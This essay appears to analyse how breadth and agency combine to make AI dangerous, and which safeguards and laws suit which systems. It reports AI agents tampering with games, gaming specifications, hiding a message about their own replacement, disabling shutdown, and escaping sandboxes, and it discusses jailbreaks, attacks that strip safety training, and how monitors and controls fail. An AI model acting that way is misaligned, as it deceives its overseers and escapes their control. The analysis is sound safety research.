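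In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim against Gallow and Thorstad's earlier *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes, and proves that random agents tend to favour power in several senses of this kind. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked this way.

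Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one of them, leaving the others equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that fears one outcome and is happy with the rest should choose A, because it guarantees an acceptable result and B gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants one outcome and dislikes the rest should choose B, which raises its chance of success from 1/3 under A to 1/2. So we can't say which option an agent would treat as more powerful without knowing something about its goals.

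The problem disappears if an agent can gain almost absolute power, because it could then get whatever it wanted most. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is much easier to predict in that case, unless the agent would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt or already expects to do well without it. We can predict much less from the argument in a world with many powerful actors, where seizing power is risky.

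Other writers disagree about how restrained a powerful AI would be. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that nation-states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps partly because they care somewhat about foreigners' welfare. Bengio and colleagues answer that agreements between rivals tend to last while neither side is sure of winning. They expect a self-preserving AI to keep a bargain with people only until it is strong enough to break it, and compare it to an invasive species that occupies the same niche as a native one.

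The critics are right that instrumental convergence alone doesn't make catastrophe likely. But their results don't show that catastrophe is unlikely, because developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. Training might produce agents that care about people, or agents that pursue a score at people's expense. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about. Settling the dispute therefore requires evidence from real systems about what goals training gives broad agents and how much power those agents could obtain.

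Some of the optimism about models' goals relies on their answers and explanations. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up research if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused on moral grounds. Thorstad also argues that a broadly trained model is unlikely to copy a simple game-playing program that learned to collect keys for their own sake, since any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. But in the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, a language model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. Being able to explain a mistake is good evidence that a model understands the task, but much weaker evidence that it will avoid the mistake.

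### How general agents behave in experiments

Games offer the closest comparison between a narrow agent and a broad one. A chess engine told to win looks for better moves. In 2025, researchers gave general reasoning models access to a computer and told them to beat a strong chess program, and some tampered with the game instead. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) found similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe, which a perfect opponent never loses. Models often changed the recorded state of the game, and some tried to alter its rules or weaken their opponent. They frequently quit when told not to lose.

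These models were broader than an engine and also had more actions available, since they could change the game's files as well as choose moves. A table can separate these two differences.

| System told to win | Can only submit moves | Can also change the game's files |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Cannot tamper | Would not tamper, because it only evaluates moves |
| General reasoning model | Cannot tamper | Sometimes tampers |

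The experiments cover only the last cell, but the others follow from how the systems work. Tampering occurs only when a broad system has a goal and the means to act outside the game, so breadth and agency interact positively for this harm. Giving the engine access to files would make no difference, and restricting the general model to legal moves would prevent the tampering.

Another difference is that the general models were bad at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a beginner's rating of 758 on its low reasoning setting. A player that can't win honestly has more to gain from cheating, so breadth may not be the only cause of the cheating. Newer models are stronger, but a top engine would probably still beat most of them.

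Comparing models of similar breadth before and after they are trained to achieve results helps show what agency contributes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four such pairs of open-weight models. Developers made the second model in each pair by training the first with reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and coding. The researchers measured how often the models gamed a specification, meaning that they scored highly by doing something their developers or users didn't intend.

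The eight test settings included:

- A sales assistant that could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.
- A data-entry task in which one file was empty, so the model could either report the problem or make up an answer.
- An email assistant that could hide a message recommending its replacement. The researchers compared this with how often it hid a similar message about a different assistant.

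The second model gamed the specification more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would take a rate of 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because developers had used so many coding problems in training. Giving models an honest alternative, or telling them not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't eliminate it.

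This is better evidence about agency than the game experiments, because each pair shared the same broad starting point. It still doesn't isolate agency, because reinforcement learning also made the models more competent, and some of the earlier models got too little done in the harder settings to have much opportunity to cheat. The researchers also planted opportunities to cheat, so the rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work.

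Researchers have also tested the claim that agents resist being turned off. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models disabled the shutdown procedure and kept working, in a few cases even when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two Google DeepMind researchers, then examined similar behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that the models they tested stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

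Their result is good evidence that these models were trying to complete a task rather than to survive for its own sake. But it is less reassuring than it may seem, because Omohundro's chess program would also resist shutdown only for the sake of its task. The result does show that a clear instruction could settle the conflict in those models. Settling it would be harder with an agent that had learned to disregard such instructions, or that met a case its instructions didn't cover.

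By 2026, AI agents had escaped from more than contrived games. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies. A feed or a Go engine could not have done this, and a non-agent without a scaffold would have had no way to carry it out. The incidents support the premises that a broad agent can find routes outside its task and will sometimes take them. They are much weaker evidence that agents want lasting power. In the incidents Bengio described, agents had escaped to cheat on tasks people had given them, and people could still investigate, retrain the models and tighten the tests.

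### How far training changes the danger

In one Anthropic test, newer models broke out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) less often than an older one. If breadth and agency made a system dangerous regardless of its training, newer and more capable agents should break out more often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model.

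That is a twelvefold reduction between two broad and highly capable agents. It is strong evidence that breadth and agency alone do not determine the danger, at least for behaviour that developers know about and can test. In the invented table above, such training would lower the chance that a broad agent acts on a route it has found, without reducing its ability to find one.

The remaining 3.1% could still matter at scale. If an operator ran 100 independent tasks like those in the test, the chance of at least one violation would be about 96% (1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰). Ordinary tasks rarely offer such a tempting way out of the sandbox, so the real rate should be much lower, but companies run far more than 100 tasks. Whether a violation does serious harm depends on what the agent can reach from outside the sandbox.

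The harder problem is that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that has learned to respect boundaries could score 3.1%, but so could one that has learned to behave well when it suspects a test. The result should make us more optimistic about training, but by less than a factor of twelve.

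### Agents that do an attacker's work

Breadth and agency also interact when the harmful goal comes from a person. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, such as by running malicious code, while agents can hack websites directly. An attacker with only a chatbot must still carry out each attack, which limits the number of targets.

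In a hypothetical example, a hacker works 40 hours a week, spends 10 hours on each target and succeeds 10% of the time. With a general agent, the hacker needs only 15 minutes to set up each attack, but the agent succeeds less often.

| Hacker's equipment | Targets a week | Chance of success | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of AI | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Broad system that gives advice | 4 | 15% | 0.6 |
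| Narrow program that repeats one attack | 160 | 0.5% | 0.8 |
| General agent that adapts to each target | 160 | 2% | 3.2 |

The interaction is 3.2 − 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 break-ins a week. The agent does more harm than the adviser even though each of its attempts is much less likely to succeed than one by the hacker. Someone who estimated the danger from the quality of a single attack would miss this.

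The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

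This supports the claim that combining breadth and agency makes existing harms worse, but not that it creates a new kind of harm. Criminals broke into computers long before they had AI agents, and the same defences still work. But a neglected weakness becomes more dangerous when an attacker can try to exploit it everywhere. An attacker who delegates the work to AI agents also no longer needs to recruit people whose conscience might lead them to refuse or inform the police.

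### Does catastrophe require the combination?

A person and a broad tool together already form a broad agent. The person supplies goals and the ability to act, and the tool supplies knowledge, much as the move-picking rule and the chess network formed a player. If breadth, competence and agency are enough for a catastrophe, it shouldn't matter whether they all belong to the software. A terrorist could follow a non-agent's instructions for making a biological weapon, or a dictator could use its advice to suppress opponents.

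Unlike an AI agent, such a person sleeps, reads slowly and usually needs other people's cooperation. A person can also be in only one place and can be arrested, while an AI agent might run as thousands of copies. These limits make a person with a tool less dangerous than an equally knowledgeable autonomous agent, but the differences are a matter of degree and shrink as the tool does more of the work. Someone who approves an AI system's suggestions without reading them adds almost nothing to its judgement and supplies all the means of acting that it lacked.

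The objection therefore refutes the claim that every AI catastrophe needs a broad AI agent. It is weaker against what Bengio and colleagues actually claim, which concerns loss of human control. If a dictator uses a tool to dominate a country, a human is still in control. That distinction helps an engineer decide which safeguards to build into a model, but it would matter little to the people living under the dictator.

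Even loss of control doesn't require much breadth. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a computer worm that spread to thousands of machines, and he could not stop it. The worm could do only a few things and understood nothing about the people trying to stop it. They succeeded within days, partly because it couldn't adapt to their efforts. Narrow systems can therefore escape their operators for a while, but breadth would make it much easier for a system to keep people from regaining control. Collusion between narrow agents would be another way to lose control without much breadth.

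A catastrophe might also happen slowly, without any escape or conspiracy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, the institutions will have less reason to respond to human interests, even if each system does exactly what its operator wants.

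A government that raises most of its money from taxes on wages, for example, benefits from keeping people educated and employed. If most revenue came from a few companies that ran automated businesses, the government could neglect its workforce and lose little income. The companies could also use their wealth to influence elections and the media, which would make it harder for voters to object. As people lost influence in the economy, politics and culture, each loss would worsen the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies such dangers as systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

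Many limited systems could produce this result together. One might handle a company's accounts, another its advertising and a third its customer service, as in Drexler's vision of separate services. Splitting up the work makes one agent less likely to seize power, but the company would still need fewer people. In the 2010 flash crash, narrow trading programs that were each well-behaved jointly produced a result that no operator could control.

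It is hard to know how much weight to give this scenario. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough precedent, since some of their governments depend little on their citizens' labour and allow them little say. But Norway also has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so losing economic leverage need not mean losing political power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism rather than a measured trend. Their argument is still enough to show that the claim of necessity cannot be assumed, because that claim leaves out a route to disempowerment without a power-seeking agent.

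Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that most of these routes would lead to catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take time to change how they work. They distinguish a system's capability from its power (its ability to change its surroundings) and argue that people can limit power even as capability grows. A company would not normally let an AI system make important decisions until the system had proved reliable in less important ones. Auditing, monitoring and restricted access can keep people in control even if models are not perfectly aligned.

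The evidence from 2026 supports part of this view. The UK agency judged that familiar defences would prevent nearly all the agent-assisted attacks it had seen, and Anthropic's sandbox results suggest that developers can correct a dangerous tendency once they find it. The test-environment escapes count against the view, because the agents' capabilities gave them some of the power that people were supposed to control, including access to systems that nobody had meant to let them use. AI agents have also improved much faster than most organisations can redesign their safeguards, though organisations may not adopt new agents as quickly as laboratories improve them.

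Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people being reluctant to give AI systems power before those systems have earned trust. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a sudden takeover by an untested agent, but not to the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which begins with systems that have earned trust and people who have good reasons to hand over each additional task.

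## Which safeguards suit which system

A safeguard interrupts one of the steps that lead to harm. These steps differ so much between a broad system and a feed that a safeguard can be excellent for one and useless for the other. When people misuse a broad system, they form a harmful aim, get access, obtain a useful answer and act on it. When a feed causes harm, its operator chooses a proxy, the software optimizes it, users see the results, and the operator keeps the feed because it makes money.

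AI companies' safety plans mostly address misuse and agents that act against their developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm to humanity. It distinguishes these two dangers from honest mistakes and from "structural risks", which arise from incentives and interactions with no single person or system at fault. A feed that shows sad teenagers more sad videos is doing what its operator built it to do, so it fits best under structural risks. The plan does not cover structural risks, partly because each may need its own remedy.

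### Safeguards for broad systems without goals

The easiest safeguard to add is training the model, after pre-training, to refuse harmful requests. This stops casual attempts, but people can often get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model ignore its safety training. In Zhang and colleagues' study of biology novices, almost 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

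Filters check requests and answers separately from the model, so a prompt that gets past the model may not get past the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested filters against 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

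That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying is still likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. An attacker who lost the account after ten attempts would have only a 36% chance. Filters therefore work best when a developer also monitors accounts. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger the monitors and giving only vetted groups access to the most dangerous abilities. But vetting may let some dangerous users through, since the five cases of possible weapons research that Anthropic blocked all involved scientists, some of whom might have passed a credentials check.

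An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can avoid most of these protections. In a hypothetical example, refusals stop half of all serious attempts, filters stop 90% of the rest, and account bans stop half of those that remain. Companies that sell synthetic DNA then catch 90% of what is left, so one attempt in 400 succeeds. An attacker who runs the model on a private computer faces only the DNA companies' checks, so one attempt in ten succeeds.

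*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, warns that people can strip most safety measures from an openly released model, and generally do. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) used one graphics processor and less than $200 to reduce the model's refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1%. *Deep Ignorance* found that removing dangerous subjects from the training data holds up better.

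For models that a company keeps private, Shah and colleagues would limit how many people can access the weights on their own and have everyone else work through secure interfaces. Releasing the weights to a restricted group protects them much less. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online, where strangers could make copies that Meta could not recall.

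Defences in society still work after a leak, because they don't depend on which model the attacker used. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Shah and colleagues also suggest using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them. But screening only helps if suppliers use it, and it doesn't stop propaganda, which requires no order from a supplier.

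None of this protects an honest user from a wrong answer, so the user has to check it. People often don't check well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave about half of 758 management consultants a business problem designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without it. Newer models make fewer errors, but people may then check less carefully.

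Shah and colleagues propose testing safeguards against misuse with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker and try to cause a harmless stand-in for the real damage. Real attackers may put in much more effort than the testers, so the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. These tests can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that using the results to estimate overall risk needs more research.

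### Safeguards for narrow optimizers

The most direct way to fix a harmful feed is to give its ranking system a better target to optimize. From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, the company cut this weight to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

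Changing one number achieved what no refusal or identity check could have, though the evidence comes from Facebook's own analysis and the number was one of many in the formula. The main weakness of this remedy is that only the operator can apply it. Facebook took three years to make a change that apparently did not reduce activity, and an operator has much less reason to make one that costs money. The new target may also be a poor proxy, as users' stated preferences partly were in the study by Milli and colleagues.

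Operators can also limit what the software does. A video platform could cap the number of similar videos in a row, and an exchange can halt trading, as one did for five seconds during the 2010 flash crash. Bengio and colleagues recommend restricting a narrow agent's actions to its specialised domain. Such limits can work even when the target is bad, but somebody has to anticipate which actions are harmful. For example, a cap on videos about self-harm would not stop a long run of videos about loneliness.

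Bengio and colleagues also suggest a short planning horizon, which makes it harder for a system to develop complex and dangerous plans. For feeds, the evidence for this safeguard comes from simulated users. The limit would have to cover the operator's own trials too, which could favor rankers that change users over a longer period. A short horizon can also make a feed worse, because a ranker scored only on the next click is not penalized for showing clickbait that users later regret.

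Outside audits can find harm that an operator ignores or hides. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two Amnesty International studies, the first published in 2023, that documented how TikTok's "For You" feed could draw children who engaged with videos about mental health toward depressive and suicidal content. The European Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion in November 2026. Finding the problems was not enough to get them fixed, since TikTok had already identified some of them in its own risk assessments, according to the Commission (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

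User choice has a weak record as a safeguard, though it is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide what is good for other people. *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla, 2022) used data from more than 20,000 volunteers to test YouTube's controls. Pressing "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Many people never change a default, and those who leave an algorithmic feed may keep following the accounts it led them to, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. Choice also doesn't protect people who never use the system, such as drivers who pay more because two petrol stations use pricing software.

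### Which safeguards transfer

The table compares how well each safeguard works in three situations. The ratings are judgements, because hardly anyone has tested the same safeguard on all these kinds of system.

| Safeguard | Person misusing a broad non-agent | Harmful feed | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Useful, but persistent attackers can get through | Little use, because nobody asks for the harm | Useful against harmful requests, less so against harmful methods |
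| Vetted access and protected weights | Strong until the weights leak | Little use, because the operator already has control | Useful against outsiders |
| Defences in society | Strong where attackers need a supplier or a security flaw | Little use | Strong against familiar attacks |
| Better target | None, because the user supplies the aim | Strong if the operator adopts it | Useful when the user's aim is good |
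| Limits on actions | Little use, because the person acts | Useful for harms someone has foreseen | Essential |
| Short planning horizon | Little use, because the person plans | Partial | Partial, and prevents long tasks |
| Outside audits | Can find dangerous abilities | Can find harmful patterns, but not correct them | Useful, but the agent may behave differently in tests |
| User choice | None | Weak, because many people keep the default | None for outsiders the agent affects |

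Vetting the employees who work on a platform's ranking code and securing the code would not change which posts users see. Age limits are an access restriction that does help, because they protect users from the system itself, whereas vetting people before they can use a dangerous model protects others from misuse.

A better training target is just as ineffective against misuse. Suppose a developer trains a model on a perfect measure of whether each answer helped the person who asked. An answer that gave a terrorist working instructions would get a high score. The developer could subtract harm to other people from the score, but measuring that harm requires recognising what the terrorist intends, which is the problem that filters already try to solve.

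### Systems that are both broad and agentic

General agents need both sets of safeguards. In the earlier example of a failing website, an engineer gave an agent a poor target, and the agent switched off error reporting to meet it. A hacker could give the same agent a clear target, such as breaking into a rival's website. Filters might stop the hacker, but the engineer's innocent request would pass. A better target would help the engineer, but would only make the agent more useful to the hacker.

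An agent also chooses its own methods and can do things that nobody can undo, so it needs further protections. The simplest is to limit its permissions. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, which gets only the access its job requires. The website agent might be allowed to restart the server and undo updates, but not to change the monitoring program. This limit would have prevented the harmful choice even if nobody had foreseen it. Such limits fail when an agent finds a way around them, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did in about 3% of scenarios in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. They also make an agent less useful, so people will be tempted to loosen them.

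Operators can require a person to approve consequential actions. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, checking each for 30 seconds would take almost 17 hours. If software forwards only the 40 that spend money, delete data or affect outsiders, a reviewer can give each one 10 minutes and finish in under seven hours. The software must recognise which actions matter, including small steps that are serious in combination. The reviewer must also keep paying attention, and the experiment with consultants suggests that many people won't.

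To catch what permissions and approval miss, people or software monitor an agent's actions and stop it if something looks wrong. Shah and colleagues warn against training the agent on the monitor's verdicts, because it may learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up.

#### A predictor that blocks risky actions

Bengio and colleagues propose that a non-agentic predictor check an agent's actions before the scaffold carries them out. The check has these steps:

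1. The predictor considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action would break the rule.
3. The scaffold blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the rule is "do not delete customer data" and an agent proposes moving old records to an archive that nobody can open. If "delete" means only erasing a file, the chance of a violation is 0.1%. If it also covers making data unusable, the chance is 90%. A predictor that assigned the broader meaning a 10% probability would estimate the overall risk at about 9%, and a threshold of 1% would block the action. This would make it harder for an agent to exploit a loophole in the wording.

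A fixed threshold can block an action that reduces risk. Shah and colleagues mention an AI agent that runs a power grid. In a hypothetical version, the chance of a blackout is 20% if the agent does nothing. The agent can lower that chance to 5% by rerouting power, to 19% by making a minor adjustment, or to 0.5% by calling an engineer.

| Proposed action | Chance of a blackout | With a fixed threshold of 1% | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with calling an engineer |
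|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute power | 5% | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Minor adjustment | 19% | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Call an engineer | 0.5% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If no engineer were available, the fixed threshold would block both remaining actions and leave the grid with the highest risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead uses the increase in risk compared with a default. For an agent's actions, the rule would be to block an action if

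log-odds of harm after the action − log-odds of harm after the default ≥ α

where α is the threshold. The paper notes that an agent needs a conservative default, since doing nothing may be dangerous. With α set at 1, the last two columns show how much this choice matters. If the default is doing nothing, even the minor adjustment passes. If it is calling an engineer, both riskier actions fail.

In log-odds, raising the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in 100 million also counts the same as raising it from 1% to about 9%. Small increases can add up. If α is 0.1, an agent could take 100 actions that each add 0.05 to the log-odds without triggering the rule, though together they could multiply the odds of harm by almost 150. The paper defines a separate limit for the risk of a whole deployment, but checking actions one at a time doesn't enforce it.

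This kind of check can guard against both sequences of harm, because the probability that an action hurts someone doesn't depend on whether the aim came from a hacker or a careless engineer. But anyone who controls the scaffold can remove the check, so it offers little protection once attackers can run the model and the scaffold themselves.

There is still little evidence that the check works. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models to estimate risk, though they accept that this would not be perfectly reliable. They say the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could get around it. That could be expensive if a non-agent needs more computing power to reach the same ability. They also say more research is needed to establish whether such a check guarantees safety, especially if an agent hides its goals.

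### Risk tiers that count strong properties

Regulators need a way to decide how strictly to treat each system. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, proposes one in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). A system's tier depends on how many of three properties are strong in it (autonomy, generality and intelligence), with an added top tier based on computing power, measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations.

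| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including simulated attacks |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approval of a company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets requirements, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
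| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

A system has strong autonomy if it can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks outside its specific training, and a significant ability to learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks. The institute puts AlphaFold in tier 1 and OpenAI's o3, which it considers general and intelligent, in tier 2.

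The institute doesn't classify recommenders, so placing one is an inference from its definitions. A feed's ranking software acts without anyone approving each choice, much like the financial trading bots that the institute lists as strongly autonomous. If it also matches an expert editor at predicting what will hold people's attention, it is strong in intelligence. It is weak in generality, so it would be in tier 2 with o3. But ordering posts may not count as a complex action in the world, in which case the recommender would drop to tier 1.

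Even if the recommender belongs in tier 2, it needs different safeguards from o3. The main concern with o3 as a question-answering system is what a malicious user might learn from it, so filters and controlled access matter most. The recommender needs a better optimization target, which the tier 2 rules don't explicitly require. The rules' limit on "major harm" could also miss the damage feeds usually do, which is spread across many users. A feed that seriously harmed one in 1,000 of its 50 million young users would harm 50,000 people without any one disastrous event. An authority would have to define major harm broadly enough to include this.

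The count is therefore a reasonable guide to how much scrutiny a system deserves, but it doesn't help inspectors much in deciding what to look for. It can also mislead them about how much scrutiny is needed. For example, the institute lists MuZero, a program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which would put it in at least tier 2.

Leading agents in late 2026 would probably reach tier 3, since they are general and can do a day's skilled work with little supervision. Their developers would have to prove mathematically that the agents would never resist shutdown. The institute expects AI to help write such proofs, and suggests it could also write verifiable code to replace neural networks that nobody can verify. But a proof would also need a precise definition of resistance covering everything an agent might do outside the computer, which may be harder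 to write than the proof itself.

### The law in late 2026

European law mostly treats powerful models and harmful feeds separately. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) defines these as models that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though regulators can also use other criteria.

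Companies that provide a general-purpose model must generally document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also test it against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties fit the hazards of a broad system fairly well. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now inspect these models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

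The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their recommenders and take reasonable steps to reduce them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) discusses the articles that impose these duties. Platforms must also pay for independent audits and offer users at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The DSA's duty to reduce risks could also require a better target or limits on what a feed shows.

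The Commission tested these powers on TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called these findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission challenged the recommendations themselves. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed shows users more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

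Martin reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok can contest the preliminary findings. If they stand, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Dittmer argues that real change will also need clear and binding rules on design. That seems right, because under a duty to reduce risk, the platform proposes the remedy, and it profits from the feed.

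In the United States, courts have acted mainly on behalf of young users. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health with services designed to be addictive, and the award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). That sum means little to either company, but similar awards to many other users could matter a great deal.

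In August 2026, a New Mexico judge fined Meta $567 million on top of the $375 million in penalties that a jury had ordered in March. The judge also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, for users under 18 (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). The changes are to last five years (The Irish Times, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children’s wellbeing*, 2026). However, they apply only in New Mexico, there is no deadline for introducing them, and Meta plans to appeal. These measures reduce children's exposure without changing what the feed optimizes. They also depend on knowing users' ages, which is hard to establish without collecting more data about children.

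A judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ruling treated a personalized feed as a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than as free speech. This reasoning makes feeds easier to regulate, but it fits poorly with the concern that a feed can change the interests it reflects.

#### Rules for a general agent

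The AI Act comes closest to covering a general agent, because most such agents contain a general-purpose model. Gipiškis and colleagues count AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, as a general-purpose system. But the duties for models fall mainly on the company that provides the model, while another company may write the scaffold and a third may give the agent access to its own bank account. The training threshold doesn't measure the scaffold or the agent's access, so a small model with wide permissions could fall below it while a larger model that only answers questions exceeds it.

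Gipiškis and colleagues note that the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to models on the market. The rules might therefore not cover agents that escape during a developer's own tests, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission's planned investigations of the two companies may show how far its powers reach.

The DSA covers online platforms and search engines, so it applies to an agent mainly when the agent is part of one. A chatbot trained to keep people talking can have the same harmful target as a feed without being a recommender on a large platform. New Mexico's order covers both Meta's feeds and its chatbots, but only for young users in that state. The AI Act's duties for model providers and the DSA's duties for platforms generally don't require the business that deploys an agent to limit the agent's permissions or have a person approve its most consequential actions.
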